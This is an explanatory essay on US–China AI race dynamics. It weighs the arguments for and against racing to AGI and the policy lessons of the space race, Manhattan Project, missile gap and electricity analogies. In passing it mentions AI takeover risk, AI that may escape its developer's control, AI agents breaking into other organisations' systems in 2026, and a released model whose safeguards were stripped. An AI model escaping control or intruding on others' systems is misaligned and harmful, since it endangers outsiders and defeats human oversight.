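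Countries can also counter this process by sharing safety methods with their rivals. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it had nothing to gain from a Soviet accident. Rendall and colleagues suggest doing the same with methods for controlling advanced AI. The country that shares them becomes safer and signals that it isn't trying to win at any cost.

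### The case for racing

The strongest supporters of racing accept that AGI could be dangerous and argue that developing it first is the best way to manage the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who disagree, fairly describe the four assumptions behind this argument: AGI is possible soon; whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else; a country's security depends on who gets this advantage; and a rival is racing or soon will be.

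Given these assumptions, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer that neither raced, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing brings dominance if the rival holds back, and is the only way to avoid being dominated if the rival races.

Amodei's 2024 proposal for an "entente", or alliance, of democracies also includes a plan for how the alliance would use its lead in AI. Authoritarian countries that refused to become more democratic would miss out on the economic benefits of AI and face an alliance with a much stronger military. The aim is to make joining more attractive than competing, so that the race ends without a war.

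Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most direct argument that racing helps safety, writing in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could give up part of its lead to make AI safe when AI begins to improve itself and the danger is greatest. It could also negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this argument. With an enmity of 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the level of safety the leader can maintain from 0.2 to 0.6.

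Other arguments favour speed in general. If AGI could cure diseases and make everyone richer, people would benefit from having it sooner. Safety research may also need powerful models, because experiments on a weak model may not reveal how a stronger one would behave, and because strong models could do some of the research. If so, slowing AI development would delay safety solutions as well as the dangers they address.

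Kreps favors speed for a different reason. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how close anyone else is. Between 1945 and 1962, similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The faster countries get through this period, the fewer chances they have to misjudge each other. AGI might then help them avoid wars, for example by simulating how a rival would react to a blockade.

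Her argument depends on countries being able to follow each other's progress through published test results or data centres' electricity use. She admits that a country that reveals its progress could lose out to one that doesn't. A race makes this problem worse because it gives everyone more to hide. She also wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, not as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first, so her case for speed gives little support to race framing.

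Kreps seems to reach the opposite conclusion about information from Armstrong and colleagues because they are worried about different disasters. Kreps fears that governments will misjudge each other and start a war, while Armstrong and colleagues fear that a developer will cause an accident because it knows exactly how close its rival is. Openness could make such a war less likely but such an accident more likely.

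### The case against racing

For most of their argument, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AGI may come soon and bring a decisive advantage. They still argue that racing is a bad idea, even for a selfish country that expects to win.

One reason is that technical safety research addresses only some of the dangers. If researchers learned to make AI do what its developers intend, they would remove the main cause of an AI takeover. But a dictator could still misuse an obedient AI, a frightened rival could start a preventive war, and rapid changes could break institutions faster than people can repair them. People might also gradually hand over power to AI, because everyone who doesn't falls behind. Dealing with these problems takes laws, treaties and public debate, which are slow, and faster computers won't speed them up much.

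Safety research may need powerful models, but a race leaves researchers less time to study each one. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to learn from each generation before a more capable one arrives. More safety funding could make up for some of this, but companies in a close race have a strong reason to put people and computers to work on the next model.

The expected prize may also be smaller than supporters of racing think. A slightly better AI may not be enough to dominate a rival, so the winner might need a long lead, which is hard to keep when a rival can steal the model. Security experts rate AI companies' defences at about level 2 or 3 out of 5, where level 5 could stop a determined operation by a powerful state. A rival that is about to lose might also sabotage or bomb a data centre.

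Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their argument by scoring each outcome for one country and revising the scores as they go. Only the order of the scores matters.

| Outcome | Racing view | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| This country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

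They say racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the last column, because a country does equally well whether it races alone or both hold back. That is true only of strict dominance. Racing still never leaves a country worse off in that column than holding back, and it leaves the country better off if the rival races.

Their conclusion therefore relies on two further claims. The first is that cooperation would bring its own benefits, such as shared safety research, so a country would do better to hold back whenever its rival does. The second is that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race, so it can't treat the rival's choice as fixed. They also allow that a race could end in human extinction, which may be much worse than losing. If so, a country should hold back even if its rival is certain to race.

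Cooperation needs ways to check that everyone is complying and to punish anyone who isn't, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. They also consider deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead. They think this might gain time but could escalate into war.

Rendall and colleagues answer Aschenbrenner more directly. His plan requires China to watch the United States approach superintelligence without attacking, and then to accept American terms. An American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States. And the plan works only if the American government wants to use its lead to improve safety, and they doubt that the Trump administration does.

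### Where the two sides part

Supporters and opponents of racing mostly agree that AGI might come soon and could be very dangerous. Much of their disagreement is about how long a lead would last. So far, competitors have caught up within months. If that continues, there is less reason to fear losing, because the winner won't dominate anyone for long. It also undermines Aschenbrenner's plan, because the winner won't have much extra time to work on safety. An AI that rapidly improves itself could turn a lead of a few weeks into an enormous one, but it would also leave people very little time to check what it was doing.

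They also disagree about what the leader would do. Anthropic's new policy is slightly encouraging for Aschenbrenner's view, because the company might still pause if it were far enough ahead. Trump's response to calls for a slowdown is less encouraging, because he cited the American lead as a reason not to slow down. A government that wants to protect any lead it has will never think the lead is large enough to let it slow down.

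Opponents of racing think China's choices depend partly on American ones, while supporters tend to treat China's ambition as fixed. Public evidence favours the opponents for now, because the Chinese government hasn't committed to racing and so still has a choice to make. The evidence would look quite different if the government began gathering the country's chips and researchers into one secret programme.

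Better evidence may not settle how bad it would be to lose the race. Some people think a Chinese victory would mean permanent totalitarian rule over the world, and others expect something more like living with a very powerful and unpleasant neighbour. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with an enmity of 1 would rather build an AI with a 1 per cent chance of being safe than let its rival build one that is certain to be safe.

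## What the space race and other analogies imply for AI policy

People who compare AI to the Moon landing or the atomic bomb are usually recommending something, because each comparison makes some policies look obvious and others odd. *Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, studies how this happens in the American decision to fight in Vietnam.

Khong found that officials use analogies to think, as well as to sell decisions they have already made. They use a past event to define the present situation, judge what is at stake and find a remedy. They also use it to judge whether the remedy will work, whether it is right and what could go wrong. In 1965 President Johnson's advisers compared South Vietnam to South Korea, which North Korea had invaded in 1950. On this view, one country was attacking another, American credibility was at stake, and the remedy was to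 send troops, as they had saved South Korea. But China had entered the Korean War when American troops approached its border. Khong thinks the memory of this is why Johnson sent troops but rejected the heavier bombing some of his generals wanted. If the analogy had only been meant to persuade the public, it would hardly have affected such details.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected that South Korea had had a stable government and an enemy that marched openly across the border, while governments in Saigon kept falling and many of their enemies were South Vietnamese. He persuaded almost nobody. Khong concluded that officials often choose an analogy for its surface similarities and keep it even after someone points out the differences. Here the similarity was that Korea and Vietnam were both divided Asian countries with a communist north.

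Sputnik and DeepSeek R1 are also superficially similar, since both were surprises from a communist rival that embarrassed Americans. A better test of an analogy is whether the new case shares the conditions that made the old remedy work. The table applies this test to four analogies for AI.

| Analogy | What matches | Policy it suggests | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space race | Rivals want prestige | A national programme with a goal and a date | AI has no agreed finish line, companies do most of the work, and the winner's product can harm outsiders |
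| Manhattan Project | Experts expect a powerful technology and fear that a rival will get it first | A crash programme paid for by the government | The bomb was one weapon under its owner's control, while AI has many uses and may escape its developer's control |
| Missile gap | Officials judge a rival from partial evidence, and some people gain from high estimates | Check the estimate before spending | Chinese models really are close, and a rival that is behind can still be dangerous |
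| Electricity | Most of the value comes from wide use | Training, standards and help for ordinary companies | Electricity could not find flaws in a bank's software or help invent its own successor |

### The space race

The race to the Moon had a clear winner when American astronauts landed there on live television on 20 July 1969. In a *Harvard Gazette* interview excerpted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, the economist Jason Furman says that AI has no finish line and that there is therefore "no such thing as winning the race".

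Furman compares the leading AI companies to carmakers raising their cars' top speed from 300 miles an hour to 400 and then 500. The fastest car matters a great deal to a racing driver, but most people can't use anything above 100. Similarly, he expects the very best models to matter for cybersecurity and some advanced research, while everyone else gets by with something much weaker. But he says investors value the leading laboratories as if one company would take most of the market, as Google did in search.

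His exceptions are the uses that worry governments most. An agency that defends power stations against hackers can't ignore top speed the way a ministry choosing software to answer letters can. The analogy also fails if a capable enough AI system can design the next one. Anyone who expects AI to take over AI research will think the race does have a finish line, or at least a point after which nobody else can catch up.

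AGI is hard to use as a finish line because people who disagree about what counts as AGI will also disagree about whether anyone has reached it. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, describes at least five races between the United States and China, including one to get AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies and one to get it into the economy. A country could win some and lose others. According to *Foreign Affairs*, neither the governments nor the companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like.

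The space race was also a contest between state programmes. Congress paid for Apollo and ended the race by cutting NASA's budget. AI is mostly developed by companies with customers and investors, so the government can't stop them by cutting a budget. A national AI programme modelled on Apollo would mostly supply money and urgency, which American AI companies already have.

The race to the Moon put very few people in danger. Haste led to deaths on both sides. A fire killed three American astronauts in their capsule during a test in January 1967, and three months later the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when his parachute failed, after a launch that engineers had considered premature. But these men had volunteered, and the race did not endanger people in uninvolved countries such as Brazil. AI can put outsiders at risk, as it did in 2026 when AI agents broke into other organisations'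 systems.

The space race resembles competition over AI most closely in the role of prestige. Joslyn Barnhart used the space race to show how much prestige drives technological competition, and thought the same could be true of the United States and China (cited in Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of the academic literature). If so, governments have some freedom to choose what to compete over. Kennedy picked the Moon because his advisers thought the United States could win that race. A president who wanted prestige from AI could pick a goal worth reaching even if another country got there first, such as a malaria vaccine that works much better than the present ones.

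### The Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission used the first recommendation in its annual report to call on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as AI at least as good as people in every kind of thinking. The executive branch could sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give what these companies needed a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which would require suppliers to fill those orders first.

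The commission thus borrowed the Manhattan Project's urgency and public funding but left the work to private companies, whereas the Army owned the original project's laboratories and factories and decided who could know what. Trump used the name even more loosely in November 2025, when he compared the urgency and ambition of his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. The Genesis Mission uses government data and supercomputers to apply AI to scientific research, and isn't a programme to build AGI.

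Palladium explains why someone might want the full version. If AI models can train better models, a leader's abilities might "take off", and the leader could use cyberattacks to disrupt other countries' attempts to train their own. AI would then be a permanent strategic advantage, worth almost any sacrifice to obtain, and it would be absurd to leave it to companies that sell help with everyday tasks such as programming and cooking. This conclusion follows fairly well from the assumptions, but as *The Manhattan Trap* pointed out, they also give a rival a strong reason to attack first.

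The history of the wartime atomic bomb project should worry anyone who wants to copy it. The project began because scientists who had fled Europe feared a German bomb. In 1942, the year the US Army took over the American work, German officials decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war and kept their own effort small. The Allies didn't know this at the time. In November 1944, an American scientific intelligence team called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved.

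The Manhattan Project did not slow down when Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test. The United States was still fighting Japan, so momentum was not the only reason to continue, but the project's original purpose was gone and others had replaced it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had resigned at the end of 1944 because he no longer saw a reason for the work. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience. Forty years later, he recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said over dinner in March 1944 that its real aim was to subdue the Soviets.

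An AGI project could end up in the same position, since there is little public evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI. Before starting one, Congress could at least decide what should happen if intelligence agencies found that China had no such programme. The commission's recommendation didn't cover this.

The project also failed to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, which tested one in August 1949, four years after the United States did. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord examined the spying at Los Alamos and concluded that key ideas in AI would leak at a similar rate even under wartime security. He therefore thinks it would be a mistake to put off safety work until just before a laboratory builds powerful AI, since rivals would be close behind, leaving very little time.

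### What researchers have learned from the nuclear comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI. They fall into four groups, which cover the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules.

Most of these scholars avoid calling the competition over AI an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a particular weapon. They call it a "technology race" instead, or build models that borrow from several kinds of contest. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race with the uncertainty of a patent race. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger, because developers feel confident enough to release less mature systems sooner.

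The same scholars accept that there could be an arms race in military AI. This makes it harder to object to the US defense secretary's January 2026 memorandum, which orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, complains that the memo mentions "the AI arms race" in passing, on its fifth page, as though nobody could dispute it. Her complaint about the missing argument is fair, but the term more or less fits an order about weapons and military software, the one place where it does. It would fit a plan for hospitals or schools much less well.

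Critics of the nuclear comparison say that AI is fast-changing software built by private companies, so rules designed for uranium won't work for it. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful. It gives researchers well-developed ideas about deterrence and stability, shows them what is likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The many articles about an "IAEA for AI" are an example. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and several researchers who studied it as a model concluded that nobody could inspect software in the same way. Some of them therefore proposed controls on chips, which are physical objects made in a small number of factories.

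The ambitious proposals came mostly from the years just after Hiroshima. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of uranium and of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing it as a way to preserve the American lead. People who cite the Manhattan Project as a reason to race usually leave out that the United States, after winning, offered to give up its monopoly on certain conditions.

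Hatz's favourable conclusion depends partly on how she chose the 43 works. She included only authors who drew on a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations about AI, which mostly excluded sceptics who simply thought the two technologies were too different. Her review is therefore better evidence that careful people can learn from nuclear history than that officials actually learn from it.

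### The missile gap

*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026), published on 6 October 2026 as Washington argued over whether to slow AI development, argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down are misreading what China can do. The analogy partly holds because in both cases the evidence about the rival is incomplete, and companies and agencies that want money have reason to prefer the frightening estimate.

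In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at GovAI, gives the most useful account of what miscounting might look like now. Qian says Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole country. American analysts made the first two mistakes about Soviet bombers in the 1950s, and Eric Schmidt made the first in 2017, when his forecast for AI followed China's official targets.

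Doctorates illustrate the second mistake. Chinese universities awarded about 50,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2022, and American universities awarded about 34,000, according to an article on the Azerbaijani news site Minval. But only 38 Chinese universities had a researcher who published at a leading AI conference in 2023–2024, compared with 150 American ones.

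Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI models vary. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says China's best models do about as well on tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy* puts the gap at two to three months. Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?*, an Indian report in Hindi, cites Stanford University's AI Index for a performance difference of 2.7 per cent in March 2026. An advocate could use the 2.7 per cent figure to alarm Congress or the 16-fold American advantage in computing power to reassure it.

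Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, no measurement can settle the argument, because any lead can look too small. A sensible lesson from the missile gap would be to choose the measure first and say what result would change the policy.

*Foreign Policy* went further in 2026 and suggested that Washington was measuring the wrong thing. According to Minval's Russian retelling, the article begins with the Air Force's forecast of 500 Soviet missiles and argues that the present mistake may be more basic, because Americans compare the technical performance of models while Beijing judges success by how widely people use AI. China's AI Plus plan has targets for the spread of AI agents and smart devices (70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030), although it isn't clear what the percentages measure. Chinese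 factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined.

This resembles the original missile gap more than it may seem, because the analysts of the 1950s were wrong about what the Soviets wanted as well as how many missiles they had. An official who assumes that Beijing wants AGI above all will see every good Chinese model as progress towards it.

The analogy shouldn't reassure anyone too much, though. The Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers in 1961, whereas Chinese models are a few months behind. Americans also have better evidence than they did then, because anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, though not the models a company keeps to itself. Even an accurate estimate of the gap wouldn't settle how dangerous China's AI is, just as four missiles could have destroyed four cities. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about Anthropic's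 Claude Mythos, arguing that people should expect a Chinese model to raise the same worries as the most powerful American one about six months later. A six-month American lead wouldn't give a bank enough time if it needs a year to repair its software.

### Electricity

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that economic power goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, whether or not it invented the technology. This spread usually takes decades. Ding studied three industrial revolutions. In the second, around 1900, Germany led in chemicals, then one of the most advanced industries, but the United States overtook other economies because it used machine tools and standardised parts in so many of its factories. In the third, Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American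 companies and offices made more use of computers.

The history of electricity shows why new technologies can take so long to raise productivity. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. A typical factory had one large steam engine that turned long shafts, with belts running down to each machine. Owners who just replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came mostly in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. The economic historian Paul David used this history in 1990 to explain why computers hadn't yet raised productivity much.

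Ding thinks the most important institutions are those that train large numbers of ordinary engineers and connect universities with companies. A government that accepts his theory would worry less about who currently has the best model, and would fund technical colleges, common standards and help for small companies. Noema's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* recommends "a diffusion-centric AI policy" of this kind. Such a programme is less urgent than a race usually implies, since little of it depends on what China does next.

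But people can also frame diffusion as a race, and many now think China is winning it. Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025) says Beijing is competing to spread its technology cheaply and efficiently rather than to develop the best AI. American Affairs suggests that China may have chosen this approach because of where it expects the benefits of AI to end up, rather than settling for second best. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who specialises in China, has said that China is many steps ahead in using AI in the real economy.

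The Minval article with the figures on doctorates argues that the United States is ahead in adoption too. It says when Chinese hospitals and government offices rushed to install DeepSeek in 2025, most bought stand-alone machines and never connected the model to their other software. Many smaller hospitals couldn't have connected it because they still kept records on paper, while 95 per cent of American doctors use electronic records. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times larger.

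Most of this evidence is about readiness for AI, and some of it is old, including a cloud index from 2022 and a count of joint research papers from 2015 to 2019. The other side has figures on actual use, such as the research company IDC's estimate, cited in the *Foreign Policy* article, that nearly half of Chinese industrial companies had adopted specialised models or agents by mid-2025. But a company can count as an adopter after one small trial, as the hospitals showed. China may well be ahead in factories and the United States in offices and hospitals. No published measure seems to combine these sectors, so claims that either country is winning at adoption deserve about as much suspicion as the missile estimates of 1959.

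The electricity analogy fails mainly because some of AI's dangers reach much further than a house fire. Early wiring caused fires, and American insurers responded in the 1890s by paying for a testing laboratory and writing a national electrical code. These rules probably helped electricity spread, because people were more willing to let it into their homes. AI needs similar testing and rules, but it could also give one country a kind of hold over another that better generators never did. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* points out that if the best models can hack anything that weaker models defend, a large lead could change the balance of power.

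Wide use can also make a dangerous model impossible to withdraw. In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because it was worried about the model's hacking ability. According to the *Foreign Policy* article, developers then downloaded the model more than 1.4 million times from Hugging Face, and within days one of them posted a version without its safeguards. Members of Congress had proposed laws that would make developers build an off switch into their AI, but nobody can switch off that many copies. A policy of spreading AI quickly therefore has to include testing before release.

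### In defence of Sputnik

The alarm over Sputnik did some good, because educators and scientists used it to get student loans, laboratories and a much larger National Science Foundation. Someone who wants more money for science could reasonably call R1 a Sputnik moment even if the parallel is poor, on the grounds that research is worth having whoever is ahead.

Invoking a rival to win support for science has worked less well since Sputnik. In January 2011 President Obama told Congress that "this is our generation's Sputnik moment" and asked for more spending on research, clean energy and science teachers. That August he signed a law capping the spending that funds such programs. In 2022, with China as a main argument, Congress provided about $52 billion for the chip industry and authorised large increases for the National Science Foundation, but later budgets left out most of those increases.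 In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half, two months before it published a plan called "Winning the AI Race". Congress kept most of the money. Fear of a rival evidently doesn't guarantee support for science, and it benefited the chip industry much more than the universities.

A second defence is that rivalry didn't prevent agreements, since the superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty while still racing to the Moon. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, argues that the two countries can cooperate on AI without trusting each other or agreeing about everything. He criticises both people who want a full treaty when the governments can't yet agree on which risks are most serious and people who think talks are useless until China is desperate.

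There is less agreement on whether the United States should get further ahead first. Noahpinion expects China to be more willing to cooperate on safety if American AI is comfortably in the lead. Nuclear history only partly supports this. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the superpowers could agree to stop the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. The United States had far more missiles than the Soviet Union when they signed the test ban in 1963, so a lead didn't rule out agreement. But Soviet missiles could already reach American cities, and the treaty, unlike the Baruch Plan, didn't require the weaker side to stay behind. China would probably reject an American proposal that it accept a permanent second place in AI, as the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan. Agreement on rules against models that help terrorists is more likely,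 because, as Singer says, such a model is equally dangerous whether it comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou.
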